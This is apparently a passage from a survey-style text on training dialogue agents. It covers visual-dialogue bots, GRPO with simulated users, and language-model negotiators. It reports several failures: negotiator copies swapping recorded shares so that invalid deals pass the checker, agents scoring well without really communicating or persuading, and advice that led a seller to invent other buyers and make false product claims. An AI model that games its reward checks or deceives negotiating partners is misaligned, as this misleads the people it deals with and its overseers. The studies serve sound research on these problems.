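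Another surprise in the table is that bots needed fewer guesses than people did with the same answerer. The choice of photographs may have favoured the bots. The researchers picked the other photographs at set distances around the secret one's feature vector, so the secret photograph lay in the middle of its pool. Unlike a person, a bot ranks photographs by their distance from its predicted vector, so even a vague prediction near the middle would put the secret one high on the list.

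### Whether the questioner uses the answers

The answerer may have mattered so little in the games between bots because the questioner made little use of its answers. Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*. They rebuilt the pair of bots trained by imitation, damaged one source of information at a time, and measured how much worse the questioner's guesses became.

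With nothing altered, the percentile rank after ten rounds was 92.6 on about 40,000 photographs. Replacing every word of every answer with a random word lowered it by 0.8 points. Scrambling the questions before the answerer received them lowered it by 3.0 points, and replacing the answerer's view of the photograph with noise lowered it by 0.4. Replacing the content words of the caption lowered it by 40.1 points, to barely above the chance level of 50.

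With so many photographs, 0.8 points is still about 320 places. But random words are also unlike anything in the questioner's training, so part of this loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information. In a cleaner test, Mironenco and colleagues changed each "yes" to "no" and each "no" to "yes", so the answers were still ordinary English but were now false. Yes/no answers made up 45% of the answerer's replies on these photographs, yet reversing them changed the score by less than 0.3 points.

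Individual games show the same thing. In one, the caption mentioned a red stop sign on a pole, and the questioner ranked the right photograph 97th. The researchers then gave the questioner false answers about cars, people and the weather, and the rank hardly changed. In another game, rewriting an uninformative caption moved the right photograph from about 9,000th place to about 50th.

A high game score is therefore weak evidence that two bots are communicating. A better measure is how much the score falls when someone damages the messages, especially when the damaged messages still look normal. The imitation-trained bots scored above 92 but hardly communicated by this measure.

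The researchers did not run these tests on bots trained by reinforcement learning. But in the rerun by Testoni and colleagues, the jointly trained questioner also gained nothing from ten rounds of answers. It repeated itself in every game, and in one it asked "is it sunny?" nine times in a row and got a yes each time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, however, had found its questions less repetitive and more closely tied to the picture than those of the imitation-trained bot. Different versions of the code may explain the disagreement.

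Better conversations alone would not have helped much. When Testoni and colleagues gave their own questioner the recorded human conversations, its guesses did not improve noticeably after the third round. Games with a questioner like this can't show whether one answerer is better than another. The human games were a fairer test of the answerer than the games between bots, because a person who reads the answers can reveal such a difference.

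### Equal scores with very different questions

Answers matter more in *GuessWhat?!*, where the questioner must find one object in a photograph without a caption. Even there, two questioners can win equally often but talk very differently. In *Beyond Task Success*, Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) compared their own questioner with the one that Strub and colleagues had trained by policy gradient.

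The researchers' questioner has one part that asks and one that guesses, and both use the same record of the picture and the conversation. Both parts first learn from human games. The questioner then plays new games, and the guessing part and the shared record learn from those conversations by ordinary supervised training. Every fifth pass returns to human questions, because the questioner's own questions otherwise drift away from them. The researchers call this method cooperative learning.

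With eight questions, this questioner found the right object in 58.4% of games, and the one trained by policy gradient did so in 56.3%. With five questions, the policy-gradient questioner was ahead by 2.5 points. The conversations differed much more than the success rates, as the table shows for games with eight questions. The figure for people's repetitions comes from *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (Testoni and Bernardi, 2021).

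| | Older imitation-trained questioner | Policy gradient | Cooperative learning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a repeated question | 93.5% | 96.5% | 52.2% | 0.8% |
| Different questions, as a share of all questions | 1.6% | 1.0% | 14.2% | 47.9% |
| Questions about location | 47.3% | 74.8% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Questions about colour | 2.8% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 15.5% |

In one game the target was a doughnut. The policy-gradient questioner established that it was a doughnut near the top, kept asking whether it was at the top, and guessed wrong. The other questioner asked about pink icing, chocolate icing and sprinkles, and guessed correctly.

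The older imitation-trained questioner repeated itself almost as often, so reinforcement learning isn't the main cause of the repetition, but the reward didn't stop it. Reinforcement learning shifted the questions towards location, which suited what the bot partner could answer.

Testoni and Bernardi found the same mismatch between success and language in three games. In one, *MutualFriends*, two players have private lists of friends and look for the one they share. Bots found the friend in 98% of games and people in 82%, but the bots' language was less varied. The researchers also combined several measures, such as vocabulary and repetition, into a score for how far each system's dialogue was from human dialogue. Across systems, this score was only very weakly related to success.

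The point at which training stops explains part of this. In all three games, the bots reached their best score early, while their language was still becoming more human, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version gets one whose language was still improving.

More humanlike questions can also raise the score if the bot uses the answers. In *GuessWhat?!*, the imitation-trained version of Shekhar and colleagues' questioner picked the correct object in 52.1% of games after its own conversations and in 60.6% after human ones. But a human question helps only if the bot has learned the words. When the bot was given a conversation in which a person asked whether a sandwich had an orange toothpick in it, it guessed wrong. In its own game, it asked whether the sandwich was on the right, and it won. "Toothpick" is rare in the training data, while "right" is common, and the bot is given the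 position of every object. A test of likeness to human speech would give the bot's question a lower score, even though it was useful.

### People answering a trained questioner

In two later studies, people answered the bot's questions, a test that Chattopadhyay and colleagues had left open. *Building Task-Oriented Visual Dialog Systems Through Alternative Optimization* (Zhou, Arnold and Yu, 2019) used a game with 20 photographs and five questions. The questioner guesses a photograph after every round and adds it to its record of the conversation. Training alternates between reinforcement learning, which improves only the guesses, and imitation of human questions, switching after each pass through the data. The researchers compared this questioner with the one from Das and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning changes the wording of the questions.

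Six students played the answerer. In most games the bot started from a caption in the dataset, but in some the student wrote the caption.

| Questioner | Percentile rank with a bot | Perplexity on human questions | Wins with people, dataset caption | Wins with people, own caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, imitation | 90.1 | 79 | – | – |
| Das and colleagues, reward on words | 94.8 | 545 | 59.6% | 29.2% |
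| With guesses, imitation | 96.1 | 61 | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| With guesses, reward on guesses | 96.8 | 55 | 67.5% | 67.6% |

The students did not play with Das and colleagues' imitation-trained questioner, so the table can't show whether reinforcement learning on words helped or hurt with people. It does show that the result was fragile, since the word-trained questioner's wins fell by half when the students wrote their own captions. Even a test with people leaves out part of what they do if it keeps the dataset's captions.

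The last two rows are easier to compare because those questioners have the same design. Reinforcement learning added only 0.7 points with a bot. With people, it added about 5 points when the caption came from the dataset, which Zhou and colleagues consider not significant, and 27 points when the students wrote the caption. The gain with a bot was probably so much smaller because the captions in that test almost identified the photograph by themselves. However, the 27-point gain comes from a smaller set of games, and the better questioner had also spent longer imitating human questions.

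Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Dialog without Dialog Data*, removed the caption. Their questioner sees a small pool of photographs and must work out which one its partner is looking at. It first learns from single human questions that distinguish two similar photographs, such as "What is in the bird's beak?". It then practises whole conversations with a fixed answerer. It is trained on whether it guesses correctly, and the error is backpropagated directly through the network, without policy gradient. The part that generates sentences stays frozen, so practice changes only what the questioner asks about and how it interprets the answers.

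The researchers also trained a second questioner the usual way, leaving the sentence-writing part free to change, and kept a third that had no practice. Workers on Mechanical Turk answered four questions from each in live games. The questioner with the frozen writer guessed right 69.4% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the one whose language could drift and 22.9% for the unpractised one. These percentages are consistent with only about 49 games per questioner, but the differences are large enough to be statistically significant.

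Practice with a bot therefore helped in games with people, and even the questioner whose English had drifted did better than the one with no practice. This result doesn't conflict with the earlier human games, because the two studies tested opposite roles, although Cogswell and colleagues present it as a contrast.

The bot scores alone could have led a developer to the wrong choice. In games with nine everyday photographs and nine questions, the drifting questioner found the right photograph with its bot partner 78% of the time, compared with 53% for the questioner with the frozen writer. The drifting questioner's perplexity was 41, compared with 2.6 for the other, so much of its advantage probably came from wording that only the bot could answer usefully. In the other five versions of the game that the researchers report in detail, the questioner with the frozen writer scored higher with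 bots too.

To find out what practice had improved, the researchers had a practised copy of the questioner make the guesses while an unpractised copy chose the questions. Across ten versions of the game with a bot answerer, accuracy averaged 72% before practice, 78% with this pairing and 81% when the practised copy did both. About two-thirds of the gain came from making better use of the answers, and the rest from asking better questions.

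## Language models as simulated users

In 2007, Schatzmann and colleagues gave their simulated users an agenda, a stack of things still to say. A simulated caller looking for a cheap Italian restaurant might start with "Italian" and "cheap" on the stack and a request for the phone number underneath. At each turn, the program takes one or more items off the top. If the system mishears "cheap", the program puts a correction on top, to be said next. Such a user always pursued its goal, but it could react only in ways covered by handwritten rules. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the later move from agendas to neural networks and then to language models, which write their own messages and can reply to anything the agent says.

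### The practice loop

Suh and colleagues took their simulated users' goals from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used a language model to summarise what the person wanted in each conversation. Practice then runs in four steps.

1. The program gives the simulated user a goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely, and sometimes a profile. One profile used by Li and colleagues describes a man of 40 to 55 with an unstable income and a direct way of speaking. The agent receives neither the goal nor the profile.
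2. A language model plays the user and converses with the agent until it ends the conversation or reaches a limit. Suh and colleagues allowed five user messages, which is enough for 91% of WildChat conversations.
3. A program scores the whole conversation. It can run tests if the task is to write code. For open-ended tasks, other language models act as judges and grade the agent with the hidden goal in front of them.
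4. The agent holds several conversations about the same goal, and the training rule makes what it said in the better ones more likely.

Unlike the fixed partner in the books game, the simulated user has no interests opposed to the agent's.

### Comparing conversations about the same goal

The usual rule for the fourth step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Strub and colleagues had trained an extra network to supply the baseline, but GRPO simply takes the average score of several attempts at the same task. If $G$ conversations about one goal score $R_1,\dots,R_G$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, conversation $i$ has the advantage

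$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where the tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This advantage takes the place of $r-b$ for every word that the agent wrote in the conversation.

Suppose four conversations with the same simulated traveller score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the agent's words in the last two conversations more likely and those in the first two less likely. If all four had scored 2, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing, despite the low scores.

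Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores are close together. Scores of 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A difference of 0.2, which may be noise in a judge's grading, then changes the agent as much as the difference between a failure and a success. Because a score counts only in comparison with the others in its group, developers often sample many more attempts per task than with earlier methods, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

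GRPO also limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of each word, and its standard form includes a KL penalty. Some developers of dialogue agents drop the penalty to encourage exploration, but this also removes a protection against language drift.

### Three systems and their rewards

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments with simulated users. In one, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of. In another, it books a trip for someone who doesn't state their preferences at first, and in a third it tries to change the user's mind. The agent practised in five of the environments, with up to 16 turns per conversation. The open model Qwen3-32B played the user in training, and GPT-4o played the user in the tests.

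The environments reward single turns, and the researchers compared ways of using these rewards. When each turn was credited only with its own reward, training collapsed, because most turns earn nothing. A question that rules out half the possible answers scores zero, although the correct guess depends on it. Das and colleagues' round-by-round reward had a similar blind spot. It worked better to give every turn the same credit, based on a total for the whole conversation,

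$$R=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-1}r_j ,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$ and the discount $\gamma$ favours early success. With a discount of 0.9, for example, a correct guess is worth 0.81 at turn 3 but only 0.48 at turn 8. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on this total averaged 0.565 over the eight environments, compared with 0.508 when the rewards were simply added up. GPT-4o scored 0.445 as the agent, and an untrained model four times as large as the trained one scored 0.313. Supervised pretraining on conversations by GPT-4o mattered too, since models that went straight to reinforcement learning soon stopped improving.

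Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by what it leads to. After a candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. Lewis and colleagues had used such rollouts to choose a message during a negotiation, whereas here they supply the reward for training. The reward for a simulated conversation is

$$R^*=S-\min(\lambda n,1)+E,$$

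where $S$ measures success at the task, $n$ is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that the user has to read and write, $\lambda$ is the charge per token, and $E$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text into words, without saying whether to remove punctuation. In this invented example, the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.1 per thousand tokens. An agent that guesses wrongly might produce a failed program after 2,000 tokens and get an engagement rating of 0.4, for a total of $0-0.2+0.4=0.2$. An agent that asks first might produce a working program after 1,200 tokens and get a rating of 0.7, for a total of $1-0.12+0.7=1.58$. A reward for the immediate reply could easily favour the guess, because it looks like an answer.

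With simulated users, the original 8-billion-parameter model passed 9.3% of programming tests and answered 11.0% of mathematics problems correctly. The version trained continuously on pairs of better and worse replies reached 13.0% in programming and 16.5% in mathematics. Instructing the original model to ask questions, without further training, gave 11.0% in programming and 12.5% in mathematics. For help with documents, the trained version raised the interactivity rating from 46 to 92, but this is weaker evidence because the reward included a very similar rating.

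Training also made the agent more likely to ask for clarification when it had no need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) uses information that exists only in training. In its programming task, the agent gets a rough description of a function and may exchange up to ten messages with a simulated colleague. The colleague has the finished code and answers questions about it but doesn't write any. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

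This reward doesn't identify which question helped. The researchers therefore train a second model, the critic, which also reads the finished code and learns to give the better of two conversations a higher total score. The critic's score for each turn becomes the agent's reward. The critic can recognise a useful question about an unusual input because the finished code treats that input as a special case. The method beat other training methods for long conversations by 6 percentage points, again with simulated colleagues. Zhou et al. acknowledge that a real colleague might have only a general idea of what the function should do.

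### How simulated users mislead an agent

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that simulated users can misrepresent how well an agent works with real people. The study tested one agent, based on GPT-5.5, on customer-service tasks and changed only the user. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading language models as users, and about 48% with two smaller models.

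Leading models are too cooperative as simulated users because developers have trained them to be helpful and explicit. People often start with only part of a request, leave out a condition or answer only one of two questions. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants make worse simulated users. When a simulated user states everything at once, the agent's questions use up turns without adding information, so training makes them rarer.

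Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied, like the negotiation partners that gave in too readily. In an example conversation from *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026), the agent asks a person played by a language model to donate to charity. The simulated donor is enthusiastic from its first message and soon agrees to give. When the agent asks how much, the donor replies, "Would \$2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" and adds how many children that would feed. A fundraiser would say this, so the model seems to have slipped out of its role, but the message is still labelled as a donor naming an amount. An agent that practises on such conversations can earn its reward without persuading anyone.

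### Users who leave things out

One remedy is to train the agent with users who say less. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All*. A language model writes the user's complete reply, and a program then replaces each sentence, with a certain probability, by the word "inaudible". The simulated user doesn't know what the agent missed. This resembles a bad telephone line more than a person withholding information, but it leaves the user's goal and knowledge unchanged.

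The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The shop tasks come from the τ²-bench benchmark, and the booking tasks come from the ToolWOZ benchmark.

| Users in training | Shop, full replies | Shop, 40% masked | Booking, full replies | Booking, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
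| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with masked replies gave no advantage when replies were masked in the test, and in the shop tasks it also lowered performance with ordinary users by almost 7 points. Mixing the two kinds of user, increasing the masking gradually, or telling the agent that replies might be incomplete didn't help beyond the variation between training runs. When told, the agent asked five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate changed by less than 2 points, and one well-timed question helped far more than a question after every gap.

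One reason may be that GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit. Suppose the traveller's date reaches the agent in one conversation but not in another. The first will probably score higher even if the agent handled the second better, so the comparison partly measures luck.

Bao and colleagues have the agent write a hidden note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training also compares turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation. For example, if the agent lacks the date at the same point in several conversations, turns where it asks for the date and goes on to succeed get more credit than turns where it repeats a failed search.

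With this method, a 2-billion-parameter model trained and tested on heavily masked replies completed 76.8% of booking tasks, compared with 72.0% for GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model completed 81.5%, compared with 74.8% for GRPO. These gains are promising but not much larger than chance variation, since three runs of the same set-up differed by up to 6.1 points. The new method also began with a short stage of imitation, which the GRPO models didn't have. But that stage alone can't explain the gains, because another method with the same start did worse than GRPO. All these tests used simulated users.

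### Simulators that learn from real users

Other researchers try to make the simulated user more realistic by training it on what people write. Naous and colleagues train a network on recorded conversations with assistants to predict the person's next message instead of the assistant's. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, they used 384,000 conversations. When their model played the user in programming and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They also found that the model's behaviour matched people's more closely than that of existing simulators. The lower success rate alone wouldn't prove that the model is realistic, since a user who wrote nonsense would lower it too.

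Predicting the exact next message is a narrow target, because the same person could have said many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward the simulator for replies that can pass as human. A language model acting as judge reads the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

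$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than those of real users.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from such pairs. If people can't tell the difference, they should pick the simulated reply half the time.

| Training of the simulator | Chosen in chats with assistants | Chosen in Reddit discussions |
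|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as human | 57% | 50% |

The ideal score for a simulator is 50%, which the imitation-trained model had already reached on chats, although Wang and colleagues present 57% as the best result. Despite the cap, the new reward seems to have overshot the ideal and produced messages that fit people's idea of a human better than real messages do. On Reddit, the new reward did improve on imitation, but no more than the similarity reward did. People judged only single replies, so the test can't show whether the simulator stays realistic over a whole conversation.

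A simulator can also rate its satisfaction with the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the simulated user writes a private assessment before each message, containing a thought, a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions. People seldom express such judgments. In the real conversations used for training, about 14% of the labelled user messages contained criticism and 1% contained praise. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore inferred the private assessments from the conversations.

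The researchers compared these ratings with the ratings people had given assistants in 909 conversations. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement on the order and 0 for none. The correlation was 0.38 for their smallest simulator and 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only instructed to play a user. For the largest simulator it was 0.38, compared with 0.34 for the instructed model of that size, a difference that could be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.38, even the better ratings are only a rough guide to what people think.

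The simulated user's ratings can still serve as a reward. A small assistant trained on them met 41.4% of the requirements on a set of real requests, up from 28.8% before training. It met 41.1% when a separate judge model provided the reward instead. The main benefit of dropping the judge was that training took less than half the computation. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded this final test, so part of the improvement may reflect that model's grading biases.

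Phan and colleagues deliberately add difficult behaviour to their simulator, MIMESIS. It first learns from human conversations, then from a dataset in which people explained why they had sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Finally, it practises 13 behaviours found in those explanations, such as gradually shifting the goal, judging by unstated criteria, or refusing to clarify. Training rewards it for showing the behaviour naturally, at a suitable moment and in keeping with the task, and penalises it for describing the behaviour instead. On a measure of how closely whole conversations resemble those of real users, the larger version of MIMESIS scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for the best general language model.

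The researchers trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5. They tested both in the eight *UserRL* environments with nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent. Its average rose to 31.1 when a coach model was added to training. The coach read the simulated user's private thoughts after each reply and wrote advice, and training gave extra weight to the words that this advice made more likely. Since the agent did better with all nine users, it probably had not just adapted to the simulator it trained with. But five of the nine were general language models, the kind of simulated user that had made customer-service tasks too easy, and the comparison included no human users.

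### A comparison that changes only the simulator

Suh and colleagues asked whether training with a more faithful simulator leads to an assistant that serves people better. They trained four copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulated user. All four simulated users came from one 14-billion-parameter model, and the judges, scoring rules and training method stayed the same.

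- The first user followed an instruction to play a person with a given goal. This is the most common kind of simulator.
- The second got a real person's opening message and wrote only the later ones.
- The third received a description of a personality, for instance an impatient user who expects quick answers.
- The fourth had learned from people's messages in WildChat, as in the work of Naous and colleagues.

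The first test used 1,024 real conversations kept out of the training data. Each assistant wrote the next reply, and three language models not used in training checked it against a list of about 11 requirements for that conversation. In the second test, each assistant talked with a simulated user that none of the assistants had trained with. This user was trained on a later set of WildChat conversations with different versions of ChatGPT. The judges used in training scored the test conversations out of 100.

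| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against the original assistant | Score with the unfamiliar user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – | 61.1 |
| Instructed to play a user | 53.6% | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Personality description | 57.7% | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Trained on people's messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 82.8 |

Each step towards realism helped, and training on people's messages helped most. It made the biggest difference in creative writing, role play and editing, where success depends on finding out what the user wants. It made no clear difference in mathematics or programming.

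The scores from training did not show this gap. When the plainly instructed model played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 and the assistant trained with the most realistic user scored 88.7. When the realistic user took that role, the same two assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5. The assistant trained with the realistic user also led the one that had practised on real opening messages, and its lead grew as conversations became longer. Realistic users' later messages are harder to handle, and an assistant trained on cooperative follow-ups has no practice with them.

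A stronger language model doesn't solve the problem if it is only instructed to play a user. When Suh and colleagues used a newer model with 32 billion parameters to play the user with personality descriptions, the share of requirements met rose from 57.7% to 59.2%, which is within the margin of error. When they enlarged the simulator trained on people's messages from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the share rose from 61.5% to 64.8%. The larger simulator also predicted real users' messages better, which supports the idea that the improvement comes from faithfulness to real users.

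The size of the benefit may depend on the set-up. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* includes a similar comparison, with smaller models and a real opening message for every simulated user. The assistant trained with an instructed user met 39.8% of the requirements, compared with 40.6% for the assistant trained with a user that had learned from people's messages. This 0.8-point gap is much smaller than the 4.9-point gap between Suh and colleagues' comparable assistants.

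### Tests with real people

The tests so far could favour the realistic simulator, because its training data and the test conversations came from the same collection. Suh and colleagues therefore recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each person chose a topic and exchanged at least five messages with two unnamed assistants. Both replies appeared side by side, the person picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers tested the original assistant, the copy trained with the plainest simulated user and the copy trained with the most realistic one.

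| Comparison | Preferred | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with realistic user, over original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with realistic user, over trained with instructed user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with instructed user, over original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

For every five cases in which people preferred the original assistant, they preferred the one trained with the realistic user in about seven. The effect is moderate, but both trained assistants were trained the same way, so the difference between them came from the simulator. People noticed no overall improvement in the assistant trained with the instructed user, although its score with the unfamiliar simulated user had risen by 12 points. Testing with another simulator therefore ranked the assistants correctly but overstated the weaker one's gain, perhaps because both had learned to produce responses the judges favored.

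Participants often described the preferred assistant as more personal and more attentive to the conversation. They preferred other replies when they wanted something short, and some found the assistant too literary. The study covers only writing tasks, and people chose between single replies instead of rating a finished text. It also left out the assistant trained with personality descriptions, which had come closer to the best one in the automatic tests.

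Two of the 2025 systems were also tested with real people. Qian and colleagues let people replace GPT-4o in two of their games. The trained 8-billion-parameter agent guessed what its partner was thinking of in 78% of games with people and 56% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o mostly answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, such as that an event had happened in the past but not very long ago. Simulated users can therefore be less helpful than people, as well as more helpful. The researchers report no games between people and the untrained agent, so the result doesn't show how much training contributed.

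Wu and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained assistant than with the original model, and they finished 10.4% sooner. They rated 57% of the trained assistant's documents as very good, compared with 39% for the original. Some complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. People took longer with the third assistant, which was only told to ask questions, than with the trained one, and one participant said it kept asking the same things.

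This success seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' result, since the user in *CollabLLM* was also a language model following instructions. The reward most likely explains the difference. Wu and colleagues compared the outcome with a finished document and penalized every token the user had to read or write, so the agent gained little from merely pleasing a friendly simulated user. Suh and colleagues relied on judges' grades alone. The assistants also differed in size, and the two studies measured people's opinions differently. An instructed simulator can evidently produce an assistant that people like better, at least when the reward is tied to the result, but when every assistant had the same reward, a simulator trained on people's messages was the better training partner.

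## Language-model negotiators trained by reward

Both sides in a negotiation want the same money or goods, so an agent needs strategy as well as politeness. The negotiating networks of 2017 also had to learn English. A general language model already writes fluent English and can negotiate from written instructions, so researchers can often skip training on human dialogues. They still have to find out whether reward training improves the model's strategy, whether the strategy works against unfamiliar opponents, and whether the model stays honest.

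### One game with three objectives

For *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein went back to the game of books, hats and balls and changed what the players earn. If a player's own objects are worth $X$ points to it, and the partner's objects are worth $Y$ to the partner, the player's reward is

$$R=X+\lambda Y.$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is the original game, which is partly competitive. With $\lambda=1$, each player earns the joint total, so the game is cooperative. With $\lambda=-1$, each player earns its own score minus the other's, so the game is zero-sum. Perfect play would average 7.5 points per player in the original game and 15 in the cooperative one.

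The model was GPT-3.5, and it learned by imitating its own better games.

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games, which gives 1,000 records, one from each player's side.
2. A program computes the average score and keeps the records that beat it.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on those records.
4. The improved model plays the next 500 games, for up to ten rounds.

At first the two copies agreed in only 6.8% of games, and the average score was 0.4. Any player that scored at all was therefore above average, so the first round taught the model little more than to finish a game. As the average rose, the filter became stricter.

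The researchers invited sixty Mechanical Turk workers to play the original and cooperative versions, and collected 1,175 games between a person and a model. The table gives the highest scores reached during training, and the agreement rates before the first round and after the tenth.

| | With a copy, before | With a copy, trained | With people, before | With people, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
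| Original game, score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Original game, agreement | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative game, score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Cooperative game, agreement | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

After training, the model reached agreement with people more often in both versions, and in the original game this accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The untrained model had invented items, misremembered its own values and recorded deals that contradicted the discussion. Dividing score by agreement rate gives about 6.0 points per deal with people before training and 6.4 after. When Liao and colleagues left out the failed games, further self-play made no difference to the score with people. The trained model did about as well with people as the imitation agent of 2017, but without learning from any human dialogues. This comparison is rough because the two teams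 recruited and paid people differently.

In the cooperative game, people could steer even the untrained model towards a sensible deal, so it scored 4.6 with them but 0.7 with a copy of itself. The trained model's score with people peaked at 11.6 and then declined. The decline must have been large, since a score of 11.6 is hardly possible when only 64% of games end in agreement.

The strictly competitive version failed. The model agreed with its copy more and more often, but in early trials with people about 95% of games ended without a deal. The researchers then tested it against GPT-4 and also found no improvement. The model had learned to record the other player's share instead of its own. Suppose two copies agree that the first gets two of three books and the second gets one. The first records one book and the second records two, so the records add up to three and the program accepts the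 deal. If the second player is a person who correctly records one book, the records add up to only two and the program rejects the deal. The "opposite day" of the two café bots was a private convention of the same kind.

This result is compatible with the theory that favours self-play in strictly competitive games, because that theory concerns ideal play, and ideal players would hardly trade here. Any deal that puts one player ahead leaves the other behind, and the player behind would do better to refuse and take the zero. Few games earned a positive score, so the researchers also kept games that ended in agreement but scored zero. Some of the successes came from swapped records, and training by imitation made swapping more common. In the other two versions, a deal benefits both players, and the filter mostly selected for valid messages and matching records, which are useful with any partner.

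Self-play added less when the model had already learned from examples. After fine-tuning on 300 human games, the model scored 4.8 with people, and two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7. After fine-tuning on games written by GPT-4, it scored 4.2, and self-play raised this to 5.8 before the score fell to 3.6 in the third round.

Liao and colleagues also had GPT-4 look for false or inconsistent messages in the games between copies. The share of these messages fell from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. They contrast this with the deception that Lewis and colleagues reported. But the count combines lies about an object's value with impossible proposals and proposals that break an agreement, so the share would also fall if the model only stopped making mistakes. Asking for a worthless hat doesn't count unless the model also misstates the hat's value.

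### Advice instead of new weights

A year earlier, *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023) had tried to improve negotiators without changing their weights. A seller asks \$20 for a balloon and a buyer offers \$10. After the game, another language model acts as a critic and gives one player three pieces of advice. That player reads the advice and the earlier conversations before the next game, while its opponent sees neither.

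In one example, a seller that had settled for \$16 got \$17 after the advice. Stronger models kept improving over several games, and buyers were harder to improve than sellers. Better prices came with a higher risk of no deal, as in the 2017 experiments. The main tests always used GPT-3.5 as the opponent, so they don't show how people would respond.

Fu and colleagues measured success by price and did not count false statements, but the example probably contains some. The critic's advice included mentioning other interested buyers, although the game had none. The seller then described the balloon as "handcrafted by expert artisans". A critic whose advice draws on common sales techniques can evidently pass dishonest ones to the seller without any reward training.

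### A buyer that learned to open low

Haggling over one price makes it easy to score a deal. If the buyer can pay at most $B$ and the seller must get at least $C$, any price between the two benefits both, and economists call the gap $B-C$ the surplus. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rewarded a buyer for its share of this gap. For a purchase at price $P$, the reward is

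$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A negotiation without a deal earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with −1. For some products the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget. Any purchase then earns a negative reward, and the buyer does best to walk away.

Buyer and seller were both copies of Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and only the buyer learned. They bargained over 802 products from Amazon's price histories in training and another 128 in testing. Each message contained a private thought, text for the other side and a formal action, such as an offer. The buyer could send up to six messages. A program blocked any seller reply that went below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from such mistakes.

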